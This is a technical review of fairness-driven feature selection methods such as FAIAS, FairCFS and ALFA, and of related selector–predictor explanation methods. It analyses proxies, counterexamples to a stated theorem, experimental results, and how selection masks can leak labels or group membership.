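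With nothing visible, the predictor outputs 0.3, the overall share of people with $y = 1$. Adding $a$ alone leaves the output at 0.3, so the change is zero. With $b$ visible, the output is still 0.3, but adding $a$ now determines $y$. The output falls to 0 for the 70% of people whose $a$ and $b$ agree and rises to 1 for the other 30%, an average change of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The selector therefore learns to show $b$, although anyone who sees $b$ can guess $a$ correctly 70% of the time. Showing $b$ also doesn't help the predictor, because its output stays at 0.3 for everyone while $a$ is hidden.

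Exclusive-or relationships are rare in data about people, but a proxy can also survive without an interaction if its effect and the direct effect of $a$ cancel out. Suppose 75% of people with $a = 1$ have a degree, compared with 25% of those with $a = 0$. A degree raises the chance of being hired by 60 percentage points, and employers' bias lowers it by 30 points for those with $a = 1$.

| Share hired | With a degree | Without a degree | Whole group |
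|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 65% | 5% | 50% |
| $a = 0$ | 95% | 35% | 50% |

If degrees are hidden, adding $a$ doesn't change the prediction, since both groups are hired at the same rate. If degrees are visible, the predictor outputs 72.5% or 27.5%, and adding $a$ changes this by about 11 points on average. The selector will therefore show the degree, which identifies a person's group correctly 75% of the time. The average prediction is then 61% for one group and 39% for the other.

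It is debatable whether those predictions are unfair. Ghili and colleagues discuss a similar case, where a group does better than the rest despite discrimination, and argue that forcing equal rates would hurt that group further. But a selector that shows the degree clearly fails to meet Wang and Huang's own goal, an input with no sensitive information.

### The predictor weakens the signal

The other assumption was that the predictor outputs the true probability in both passes. The 2019 objectives work against this because the predictor learns the real effect of $a$ only from masks that happen to show $a$.

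A case with $a$ as the only feature shows how much this matters. Let $a$ match the outcome for 80% of people, and let the selector show it with probability $p$. When $a$ is hidden, the predictor outputs 0.5. When $a$ is visible, it gives the matching outcome a probability $q$, which for an honest prediction would be 0.8. Counting the sensitivity loss as the change in probability, the part of the predictor's loss that depends on $q$ is

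$$-\,p\,\bigl[\,0.8 \ln q + 0.2 \ln(1 - q)\,\bigr] + (1 - p)(q - 0.5), \qquad q \ge 0.5.$$

Starting from $q = 0.5$, a small increase in $q$ lowers the first term at a rate of $1.2p$ and raises the second at a rate of $1 - p$. If $p$ is below about 0.45, the second term rises faster than the first falls, so the best predictor ignores $a$. At $p = 0.5$, the best value of $q$ is 0.553. Adding $a$ then changes the output by 0.05, while the true effect is 0.30.

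So the selector loses its signal well before it stops showing $a$. Lowering $p$, which the selector's own objective encourages, makes this happen sooner. Useful training has to happen early, while the predictor still reacts to $a$, but that is also when the predictor's outputs are furthest from the true probabilities. An obvious repair would be to compute the selector's loss with a separate network trained only for accuracy on random masks, but the method would then need more than one classifier.

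### Testing for proxies directly

Statistical tests can check, without using a predictor, whether a feature carries information about $a$. They usually test for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one of them gives no further information about the other.

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) looks for a set of features such that, once they are known, the outcome is independent of the group $a$. If a predictor is given such a set and outputs true probabilities, adding $a$ does not change its output. The sensitivity loss is then zero, so the selector would avoid these sets. Removing proxies requires a different test, which checks whether the features themselves are independent of $a$.

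Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, build a selection method on that test. The user first names "admissible" features, through which the sensitive feature may legitimately affect the outcome, such as the type of loan an applicant chooses. The algorithm then works in two phases:

1. It keeps every feature that is independent of $a$, given some subset of the admissible features.
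2. From the rest, it keeps every feature that is independent of the outcome, given the admissible features and those kept in phase 1.

The second phase lets in features that carry information about $a$, on the argument that the best possible predictor would not use them. In the exclusive-or example, with no admissible features, phase 1 rejects $b$ and phase 2 readmits it, because $b$ alone carries no information about $y$. Readmitting $b$ is harmless if the predictor is optimal, and Galhotra and colleagues point out that their guarantee for these features depends on optimality. In their experiments, classifiers gave weight to a number of features from the second phase. The method does better than the selector in the degree example. A degree is related both to $a$ and to being hired, so it fails both tests and the algorithm drops it.

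The guarantee also assumes "faithfulness", which rules out independence that arises because effects happen to cancel. Without this assumption, testing features one at a time can miss a proxy made of several features. Suppose $b$ is a coin toss and $c$ is 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ. Each alone is independent of $a$ and passes the first phase, but together they reveal $a$ completely. A faster version of the algorithm, which tests features in groups and splits any group that fails, would also let both through after the last split, when it tests each alone.

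The selector would detect this pair if its predictor outputs true probabilities. If $y$ matches $a$ for 80% of people, adding $a$ changes the prediction by 0.30 when at most one of $b$ and $c$ is visible, but does not change it when both are. The selector therefore learns to hide at least one of them. This helps with data such as browsing histories, which *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives as an example of features that together can reveal a person's gender.

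Independence tests also make mistakes when there are many features and few people. In a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, Galhotra and colleagues' one-at-a-time version wrongly dropped about 47 harmless features, while the grouped version dropped fewer than five. On real data, predictions from their selected features depended little on the sensitive feature. The conditional mutual information between the two, given the admissible features, is zero when they are conditionally independent. On Adult it was 0.01 for the predictions and 0.03 for the true outcomes.

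Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that there is no clear standard for choosing the admissible features and that the choice can change the result. Their method, FairCFS, does not require them. It starts from the outcome's Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all others redundant for predicting the outcome. From this set it keeps only the features that are independent of the sensitive feature given some subset of the sensitive feature's Markov blanket. In the exclusive-or example it would drop $b$ permanently.

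The authors compare FairCFS with methods that use the whole Markov blanket of the outcome. One of these is called CFS. With logistic regression as the predictor, three of their seven datasets gave these results:

| Dataset (sensitive feature) | Accuracy, CFS | Accuracy, FairCFS | Gap in positive predictions, CFS | Gap, FairCFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (age) | 72.7% | 69.8% | 10.8 points | 1.2 points |
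| COMPAS (sex) | 67.6% | 57.2% | 24.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Credit card clients (sex) | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.6 points | 0.0 points |

Ling and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable, which overstates it. In the credit card data, 77.9% of clients did not default, so predicting "no default" for everyone matches FairCFS's accuracy and its perfect parity. In German Credit, 70% of applicants are good risks, and calling everyone a good risk would have been slightly more accurate than FairCFS. On these two datasets, the features FairCFS kept were close to useless at the usual cut-off. Direct tests do find proxies, but they cannot keep the useful part of a proxy.

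A proxy can also reveal sensitive information about only a few people. The selector's loss is an average over everyone, so a feature value that reveals this information for 1% of the population hardly affects the loss. If $\beta$ is 0.6, as in the pure-proxy example, the average update for such a feature is −0.0008 times the step size, about a sixtieth of the −0.048 for the pure proxy.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for such cases. The test finds the value or range of values of a feature at which the share of people from one group is highest. It flags the feature if this share reaches a threshold, which is lower for smaller groups so that the test requires equally strong evidence for each. At one setting the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 83% for a group that makes up a fifth.

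In simulations with a value that only 1% of records had, the correlation between feature and group never rose above 0.19, even when 92% of the people with that value belonged to the group. On Adult, the test flagged "Husband" as a proxy for men and "Wife" as a proxy for women. Sharma also trains a second model to adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it. In census data from California, where the lowest levels of education were a proxy for one racial category, the adjusted feature kept between 51% and 89% of its contribution to accuracy at three settings of the adjustment. But the test examines one feature at a time, so a pair like $b$ and $c$ would also pass it.

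## The 2024 version and its fairness guarantee

Jang and colleagues keep the random mask and the two passes of the 2019 game, but change nearly everything the two players optimise. They also add a theorem, false as stated, that the sensitivity loss is an upper bound on the predictor's departure from equalized odds. A predictor can ignore the sensitive feature and still treat the groups very differently by using a proxy, so a low training loss does not prove fairness.

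### The new objectives

The 2024 sensitivity loss measures the difference between the two outputs with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_l P_l \ln \frac{P_l}{M_l} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_l Q_l \ln \frac{Q_l}{M_l}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Its maximum is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), reached when the two distributions put all their probability on different classes.

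Before comparing the outputs, Jang and colleagues sharpen the second one. The predictor computes a score $z_l$ for each class, and its last layer turns the scores into probabilities. Sharpening multiplies the scores by $\gamma = 10$ first:

$$h_l^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s} \cup \{k\}) = \frac{\exp(\gamma z_l)}{\sum_j \exp(\gamma z_j)}.$$

With two classes, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.999999. The sensitivity loss is then an average over the set $A$ of groups, each with its own distribution $D_a$ of people:

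$$l_{sens}(\theta, \phi) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim D_a} \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s} \sim \pi_\theta} \Bigl[ \text{JS}\bigl( f^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s}) \,\|\, h^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s} \cup \{k\}) \bigr) \Bigr].$$

Each player also gets an accuracy term of its own. The selector's is ordinary cross-entropy on the first pass, without the added sensitive feature. The predictor's is generalized cross-entropy on the second pass, with it. If $f_y$ is the probability given to the right class, the two terms are

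$$l_{ce} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ -\ln f_y^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s}) \bigr] \qquad \text{and} \qquad l_{gce} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1 - f_y^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s} \cup \{k\})^q}{q} \right], \quad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, the second formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 1$ it is simply one minus the probability of the right class. Its gradient equals that of cross-entropy multiplied by $f_y^q$, so people whom the predictor already classifies well count for more than they otherwise would. The full objectives are

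$$\min_\theta\; l_{ce} - l_{sens} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\phi\; l_{gce} + \lambda\, l_{sens}.$$

The game is not zero-sum, because the two players' losses add up to $l_{ce} + l_{gce} + (\lambda - 1)\, l_{sens}$ rather than to a constant. Even at $\lambda = 1$, where the sensitivity terms cancel, both accuracy terms remain. The players still push the sensitivity loss in opposite directions, but a change that makes both passes more accurate can now lower both players' losses at once.

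### What the changes repair

The stated purpose of the selector's cross-entropy term is to make sure the selector keeps features the task needs. In the 2019 version, showing weekly hours did not improve the selector's objective if hours were unrelated to sex. Now, if hours let the predictor replace a 50% forecast with a 90% forecast that is right 90% of the time, showing them lowers the selector's average cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.33. The new algorithm also starts every selector parameter at 1 instead of at random. If the selector has the same form as in 2019, each feature begins with a 73% chance of being shown.

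Jang and colleagues don't explain why they average by group. One effect is to give small groups more weight, so the changes for a group with 10% of the people now make up half of the loss instead of a tenth. They also don't explain why they replaced the norm with a divergence. The old formula divided zero by zero whenever both passes gave the same output, which the divergence avoids. Without sharpening, the divergence also shrinks with the square of the difference between the outputs, so small remaining effects of the sensitive feature produce hardly any gradient.

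The change to the predictor's accuracy term may be the most useful. In the 2019 version, the selector's signal weakened as masks that showed the sensitive feature became rare. In the 2024 version, every second pass includes the feature and counts towards accuracy.

Suppose again that $a$ is the only feature and matches the outcome for 80% of people, and let $q = 1$. If the selector always hides $a$, the first pass outputs 0.5. A predictor that also ignores $a$ in the second pass has an accuracy loss of 0.5 and no sensitivity loss. One that follows $a$ with full confidence has an accuracy loss of 0.2 and a sensitivity loss of 0.216. The second predictor has the lower total loss when $\lambda$ is below about 1.4, so the selector still gets a strong signal even though it never shows $a$. Above that value, the predictor does best by almost ignoring $a$, and the selector gets almost no signal.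 Raising $\lambda$ to get more fairness can therefore bring the old problem back.

### Sharpening also measures confidence

Jang and colleagues explain that sharpening makes the second output approximate a one-hot vector, which gives one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0. They chose the sharpening factor of 10 empirically. Because they sharpen only one of the two outputs, the loss can be positive even when the sensitive feature has no effect.

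Suppose a predictor ignores $x_k$ and outputs 0.6 and 0.4 in both passes. Sharpening turns the second output into 0.983 and 0.017. Averaging this with the first output gives 0.791 and 0.209. The two halves of the divergence are then 0.047 and 0.085, which add up to a loss of 0.13 nats. The table repeats the calculation for other outputs. Its last two columns assume that the stated probability is correct.

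| Output for the likelier class | Sensitivity loss | Selector's cross-entropy | Selector's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.132 | 0.673 | 0.541 |
| 0.70 | 0.116 | 0.611 | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.426 |
| 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.325 | 0.289 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.053 |

The predictor can thus lower its sensitivity loss by exaggerating its confidence. Generalized cross-entropy also encourages overconfidence. If 60% of a group have the positive outcome, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at a forecast of 0.6, while the generalized version is lowest at 0.69 for $q = 0.5$ and at 1 for $q = 1$.

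The last column is also relevant to the equilibrium where the predictor ignores the sensitive feature. In the 2019 version, the selector's loss at that equilibrium was the same whichever proxies it showed. In the 2024 version, if half of the people have the positive outcome and the predictor's probabilities are correct, the selector does better by showing any informative proxy than by showing nothing.

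### Whether the selector still hides proxies

In the earlier pure-proxy example, the 2019 selector learned to hide the proxy $z$. With the same assumption that the predictor outputs correct probabilities in both passes, the 2024 objective gives these values:

| | Cross-entropy | Sensitivity loss | Selector's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ hidden | 0.693 | 0.216 | 0.477 |
| $z$ shown | 0.573 | 0.127 | 0.446 |

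Showing the proxy $z$ worsens the sensitivity term of the selector's objective by 0.089 but improves the accuracy term by 0.120, so the selector shows it. The margin is narrow, and a user cannot adjust the balance between the two terms because $\lambda$ appears only in the predictor's objective. The printed algorithm differs from the printed formula in that it omits the sharpening and sums over the groups without dividing by their number. Under the algorithm, showing $z$ worsens the sensitivity term by 0.066, and the selector again shows it.

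But the assumption of correct probabilities is less plausible here than for the 2019 game, because the 2024 predictor's first pass is trained only to match the sharpened second pass, not on true outcomes. If the second pass follows $a$, the first pass can best match it from $z$ alone by giving the class that $z$ indicates a probability of 0.998, although that class is right only 74% of the time. The cross-entropy then rises to about 1.6, and the selector does hide $z$, but only because the predictor is overconfident. It would hide a feature unrelated to sex for the same reason. Which case a real run resembles depends on how far the predictor's training has gone.

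### The theorem and a counterexample

Theorem 1 concerns any predictor and any set of selected features. It measures the violation of equalized odds as a sum over the possible outcomes:

$$\sum_{y} \Bigl|\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(f(\mathbf{x}) = y \mid Y = y, A = 0)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(f(\mathbf{x}) = y \mid Y = y, A = 1)\bigr] \Bigr| \;\le\; l_{sens}.$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, the left side is the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in true negative rates, which can be as large as 2. The right side cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so any predictor with a larger summed gap is a counterexample.

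A larger constant does not help either. Suppose the data on the 200 employees include a form of address, "Mr" or "Ms", that matches sex exactly. The selector hides sex and shows the form of address. The predictor ignores the sex column and gives every "Mr" a 99.9% chance of a high income and every "Ms" a 0.1% chance. Adding the sex column does not change its outputs, and sharpening an output of 0.999 changes it very little, so the sensitivity loss is about 0.0003. Yet the predictor finds almost all the high earners among the men and almost none among the women, and the reverse is true for low earners, so the summed gap is very nearly 2.

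This predictor is also close to what the training rewards. If $q = 1$ and these are the only two features, then for every positive $\lambda$ the predictor minimizes its objective by labeling every man high and every woman low with complete certainty.

Jang and colleagues leave the proof to supplementary material and state the theorem in the main text without further assumptions. The theorem would still fail under either of two natural assumptions. The first is that the selector works, so that the visible features are independent of the group. Let $x$ be a coin toss that equals the outcome for everyone in one group and is unrelated to it in the other. A confident predictor that copies $x$ has a sensitivity loss near 0, but it is always right in the first group and right half the time in the second, so the summed gap is 1. The second assumption is that the sharpened output always picks the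 true class. If the first pass gives that class a probability of 1 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the loss is 0.108 and the summed gap is again 1.

### The experiments

Jang and colleagues tested FAIAS on Adult with sex as the sensitive feature, on COMPAS with race, and on CelebA with sex. On CelebA, the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive. The researchers used two existing image networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, to turn each photograph into 1,024 numbers per network, and added sex as one more column. They measured fairness by the equalized odds difference, which accounts for both true positive and false positive rates.

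The competitors included adversarial debiasing, calibrated equalized odds postprocessing, the method of Madras and colleagues, and Learning from Failure (LfF), which reweights training examples based on the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. Another curve shows the best trade-offs available from post-processing the baseline's output. The baseline had the same architecture as the FAIAS predictor and received all the features, a control that the 2019 comparison lacked.

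The main text gives only one result as a number. On CelebA with VGG19, FAIAS cut the baseline's fairness violation by "almost 50%" and was more accurate. The other results appear only in plots of accuracy against the equalized odds difference, where each method's line shows its results at different fairness settings. Jang and colleagues conclude from these plots that FAIAS has the best trade-off on all three datasets, though in the abstract they claim only "comparable or better" results.

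Even the halved violation is hard to interpret. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, the baseline had an explicit column for sex, and some of the improvement may come from no longer using it. Testing the same network with that column deleted would show what the selector adds to fairness through blindness, but the plots don't include this control for any dataset. Jang and colleagues also infer from the smaller gaps that the selector eliminated the sensitive information. The main text doesn't report any attempt to predict sex or race from the features that remained visible, and it doesn't list those features.

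The best evidence for the selector comes from an ablation, an experiment that swaps out one part of a method. Jang and colleagues trained FAIAS on Adult and COMPAS, froze the selector, and passed the features it chose to adversarial debiasing, whose classifier had the same structure as their own predictor. They report that this combination was fairer than adversarial debiasing with all the features and sometimes more accurate, including on COMPAS. Combining LfF with adversarial debiasing improved fairness but greatly reduced accuracy. The complete FAIAS did best. These comparisons, too, appear only in plots.

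So the selector seems to remove something that the adversary failed to neutralise. The ablation does not show whether that was a set of proxies or mainly the sensitive feature, since adversarial debiasing on its own received both. LfF is also a weak comparison for the selector because it does not select features. A feature-selection method such as the one by Galhotra and colleagues would have been a closer match.

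The last experiment, run only on CelebA, replaced the predictor's generalized cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy. In the plots, the generalized version does better on both fairness and accuracy. This was surprising because earlier work had used that loss to train biased models on purpose, since its focus on easy examples tends to amplify bias in the data. Jang and colleagues suggest that the selector filters out the biased features first, so the predictor concentrates on simple, harmless features. Another possibility is that ordinary cross-entropy conflicts with the sharpening. It rewards a forecast of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.6, but the sensitivity loss penalises that forecast for being unconfident. Repeating the test without sharpening would help to separate the two explanations.

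### Perturbing the representation instead

Wang, a co-author of both versions of FAIAS, later worked on a game in which the maximising player makes predictions more unfair on purpose. Jung, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Latent Feature Augmentation for Fairness*, call the method ALFA. It starts from a trained network, which they divide into an encoder that computes the representation $z$ and a last layer $g$ that draws a straight boundary through it. The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the representation of each person, with both parts of the network frozen:

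$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; L_{fair} - \alpha\, D(z, z + \delta), \qquad L_{fair} = \pm\,\text{Cov}\bigl(a,\, g(z + \delta)\bigr).$$

The covariance measures how strongly group membership is associated with which side of the boundary people fall on. Its sign follows the data, so if men are more often high earners, the attack pushes men towards "high" and women towards "low". The limit $\epsilon$ is people's average distance from the boundary. $D$ is the Sinkhorn distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the perturbed points closer to the originals.

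The attack uses equal numbers of people from each combination of group and outcome. If $\alpha = 0$ and the limit applies to each person separately, the solution is to move everyone in one group the full distance $\epsilon$ perpendicular to the boundary, and everyone in the other group the opposite way, whatever their true outcomes.

Fine-tuning then adjusts only the last layer, with the original points $X_c$ and the perturbed points $Z_p$ both keeping their true labels:

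$$\min_{g}\; \frac{1}{|X_c| + |Z_p|} \Bigl( \sum_{i \in X_c} l_{ce}\bigl(g(z_i), y_i\bigr) + \sum_{j \in Z_p} l_{ce}\bigl(g(z_j + \delta_j), y_j\bigr) \Bigr).$$

If the attack pushes a low-earning man to the "high" side of the boundary, he is still labeled "low", so the boundary has to move to classify him correctly. The attack runs only once, before fine-tuning, and took 16 seconds on Adult. In FAIAS, by contrast, the players keep updating in response to each other.

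The table gives accuracy, followed by the sum of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, with sex as the sensitive feature. The covariance penalty is a simpler method that trains a model to keep the covariance low from the start. Logistic regression has no encoder, so ALFA perturbs the input features.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Covariance penalty | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|
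| Adult, logistic regression | 84.7%, 0.198 | 84.3%, 0.100 | 84.6%, 0.062 |
| Adult, neural network | 85.3%, 0.177 | 85.2%, 0.111 | 82.4%, 0.066 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 65.8%, 0.532 | 65.7%, 0.067 | 66.9%, 0.088 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 67.1%, 0.370 | 67.3%, 0.112 | 67.0%, 0.041 |

ALFA greatly reduces the gap in every row, and in three of the four it beats the simpler penalty. The size of the reductions is less certain, because Jung and colleagues picked each method's reported setting from the plotted trade-offs, which favours methods with many settings. In other tables in the same paper, ALFA's gap is 0.097 for the Adult network and 0.079 for the COMPAS one. The gains were smaller on CelebA's attractiveness task, where the gap with a ResNet-50 fell from 0.446 to 0.421 and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 80.9%. Jung and colleagues did not test FAIAS.

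Jung and colleagues also present a theorem that this retraining never increases the summed gap. They argue that the perturbed points give the badly treated group more influence on the boundary, which shifts the boundary in the right direction. Their proof does not limit how far the boundary moves, so it does not rule out an overshoot that reverses the gap.

ALFA does not try to remove sensitive information. The encoder stays frozen, so each real person's representation contains as much information about their group as before. The predictions can even move further from demographic parity. In one test, the task was to detect toxic language in Wikipedia comments, and the sensitive feature was whether a comment contained a word such as "gay" or "straight". With the language model BERT as the encoder, ALFA reduced the summed gap from 0.074 to 0.032, but the difference in the rate of positive predictions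 grew from 0.204 to 0.221.

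## Selectors that pass information through the mask

The 2019 experiments used one set of selection probabilities for everyone, but the equations in both FAIAS papers let those probabilities depend on each person's features. If the selector hides different features for different people, the predictor can learn sensitive information about a person from the pattern of zeros, even when the visible values reveal none. Researchers found this problem in related methods that pair a selector with a predictor to explain classifications.

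### How one pixel can identify a digit

These methods look for the few features that matter most in each individual case, such as the pixels that make an image a 7. Two well-known examples are L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019). Their selector and predictor cooperate. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that both methods solve essentially the same problem:

$$\max_{\theta, \phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}, y}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s} \sim \pi_\theta(\mathbf{x}, \cdot)} \bigl[ \log f_y^\phi(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s}) - \lambda R(\mathbf{s}) \bigr].$$

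Here $f_y^\phi$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct class, and the penalty $R$ grows with the number of features shown. INVASE penalizes every visible feature, while L2X limits their number in advance.

This objective doesn't require the predictor to use the visible values. Lemma 1 of the paper shows that if the features fully determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector shows at most one feature per input. The proof relies on there being $d$ masks that show exactly one of the $d$ features, which is enough to give every class its own mask. The selector classifies the input itself and shows the feature assigned to that class. The predictor then infers the class from the feature's position and ignores its value. This is perfectly accurate, and any solution that shows more features incurs a higher penalty.

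If the outcome is uncertain, each mask can stand for a probability forecast instead of a class. An image of 784 pixels has 307,721 masks that show two pixels or fewer, so the forecasts can be fine-grained.

L2X learned such a code. Jethani and colleagues trained it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and let its selector show the predictor only one pixel per image. L2X classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given every pixel. The value of one pixel isn't enough to identify digits that accurately, so the selector must have conveyed the digit through its choice of which pixel to show.

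### Training the predictor on random masks

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X, on masks that show each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. These masks carry no information about the class, so EVAL-X has to learn from the visible values. If trained perfectly, it outputs the true probability of each class given those values. Their remedy, REAL-X, also trains its predictor only on random masks, so the selector has to find features that this predictor can use.

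The table gives the accuracy on MNIST. BASE-X is a control that copies REAL-X's optimisation technique but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing, while REAL-X's falls by only 7 points. EVAL-X and REAL-X's predictor were trained on the same kind of random masks, so the 7-point loss may come from REAL-X's selector exploiting quirks of the particular predictor it was trained with.

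Another experiment used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The three jointly trained methods were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors, but only 52% to 54% accurate under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

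The drawback of random masks is that the predictor must handle every possible subset of features. On three synthetic datasets, 3% to 11% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

EVAL-X can also fail to detect an encoded label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations of text classifications using only the label that a model had predicted. With ten words or word fragments visible, EVAL-X still recovered the label with 83.7% accuracy, and the test did not flag the explanations as encoded. EVAL-X treats the visible words as if they had been chosen at random. If a selector first classifies a mixed review as negative and then shows only its complaints, EVAL-X will also predict negative, because the complaints really are negative.

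### Opponents that make codes useless

Researchers in text classification tried a different remedy, adding players to the game. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) give a simple example of a code, in which the selector shows only the first word of a text for one class and only the last word for the other. They add a second predictor that reads the hidden words, and penalise the selector if this predictor does well. A selector that shows only a code leaves the informative words hidden, so the second predictor can use them.

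*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses three players for each class. For the class "negative", one selector picks words from negative reviews. A second selector picks words from positive reviews and tries to make them look as if they came from negative ones. A discriminator tries to tell the two selections apart, and the first selector is rewarded when the discriminator succeeds.

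Imagine that commas appear in 90% of the reviews of both kinds, while "gross" appears in 20% of the negative reviews and 2% of the positive ones. If the first selector uses commas as its code, the second can show commas equally often, and the discriminator learns nothing. If the first selector shows "gross" whenever it can, the second can do so in only 2% of its reviews. In general, the second selector's best strategy is to show word $i$ at the rate

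$$\min\{\text{rate at which the first selector shows } i,\; \text{share of positive reviews that contain } i\}.$$

The first selector therefore does best by choosing words that are more common in negative reviews. Chang and colleagues conclude that such codes will not arise in their game. Their proof assumes that words occur independently within each class and that the selectors choose each word independently, so it does not cover codes based on word order or combinations of words. The basic argument may still apply to those codes, since the second selector can copy any pattern that positive reviews allow, but it would have to learn to do so during training.

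Their experiments compared the selected words with passages that people had marked as relevant. For comments on a beer's appearance, 76.2% of the selected words fell in marked passages, compared with 72.0% for an ordinary cooperative pair. For aroma, the figures were 50.3% and 70.5%. The comparison does not directly test for codes.

### Random values instead of zeros

The most recent approach, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), changes what the predictor sees in place of a hidden feature. The paper begins with a theorem about "switch features", which matter only through the range they fall in. In one of its examples, a café's profit depends on iced drinks when the temperature is 20°C or above and on hot chocolate when it is below. A jointly trained selector and predictor can hide the temperature on every warm day and treat the zero that replaces it as meaning "warm". This predicts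 just as well as showing the temperature and incurs a smaller penalty, so training favours it. The pair can therefore omit a switch feature at least as often as its most common range occurs, which is half the time if two ranges are equally common.

Hide&Seek fills the gap with a random value. Each feature gets a weight $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j,$$

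where $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw from that feature's values in the data. The selector and predictor train together to lower the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the average weight. The penalty starts near zero and grows during training, so that the pair first learns to predict and then to hide. Because the weights vary smoothly, ordinary gradients reach the selector.

In the main test, each case had 11 features, and the sign of the last one determined which of the others affected the outcome. A method should therefore always select the last feature. Over 20 runs on each of three such datasets, INVASE did so in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median of 100%. Hide&Seek took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. When Ellinson and colleagues raised the correlation between features to as much as 0.9, Hide&Seek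 still selected the last feature in more than 99.4% of cases.

It did less well on real credit card records with artificial outcomes. On the three tasks with a switch feature, it had the best overall score, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. On one of the tasks without a switch feature, it found 67% of the important features, while INVASE found all of them and selected no irrelevant ones.

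Ellinson and colleagues state that leakage is impossible in an idealised version, where every weight is 0 or 1 and the random values fit the person's visible features. The version they tested uses fractional weights and draws each random value separately. Fractional weights would be a problem in fairness data, which contain many yes-or-no columns. If a column is 1, the random draw is 0 and the weight is 0.3, the predictor receives 0.3. No real record has that value in a yes-or-no column, so the selector can use it as a signal.

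### A message about the group

The same trick works for a sensitive feature. Suppose weekly hours are unrelated to sex and nobody's scaled hours equal exactly 0. A selector that sees each person's sex can show hours for men and replace them with 0 for women. A 0 in that column then means "woman", so the selector can pass on each person's sex even while hiding the sex column from the predictor.

If the selector shows hours with probability $p_1$ for men and $p_0$ for women, and the groups are equally large, the best guess of a person's sex from the mask alone is correct with probability

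$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_1 - p_0|.$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, that is 85%. A selector fixed for everybody has $p_1 = p_0$, which leaves the guess at 50%. The same holds for any number of features. Let $I$ be the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and let $\mathbf{x}_s$ be the visible values. Then

$$I(a;\, \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{x}_s) = I(a;\, \mathbf{s}) + I(a;\, \mathbf{x}_s \mid \mathbf{s}).$$

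The first term on the right is the information about $a$ in the mask itself, and the second is what the visible values add. With a fixed selector, the mask is independent of the person and the first term is zero, though proxies may still make the second term large. A selector that depends on the person can make the first term as large as the full uncertainty about $a$. Withholding $a$ from the selector doesn't prevent this, because the selector can infer the group from proxies and then hide the proxies too.

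Whether training would produce such a message depends on the objective. The 2019 objective discourages one, because adding $a$ changes nothing if the mask already reveals the group, but the 2024 accuracy term encourages one whenever the group helps to predict the outcome.

The simplest case for comparing the two effects has two equally large groups and no other informative feature visible. The predictor outputs correct probabilities, and the selector either reveals nothing about $a$ or reveals $a$ completely through the mask. The table shows the selector's total 2024 loss, which it is trained to minimise.

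| Share of people whose outcome matches $a$ | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.541 |
| 70% | 0.478 | 0.494 |
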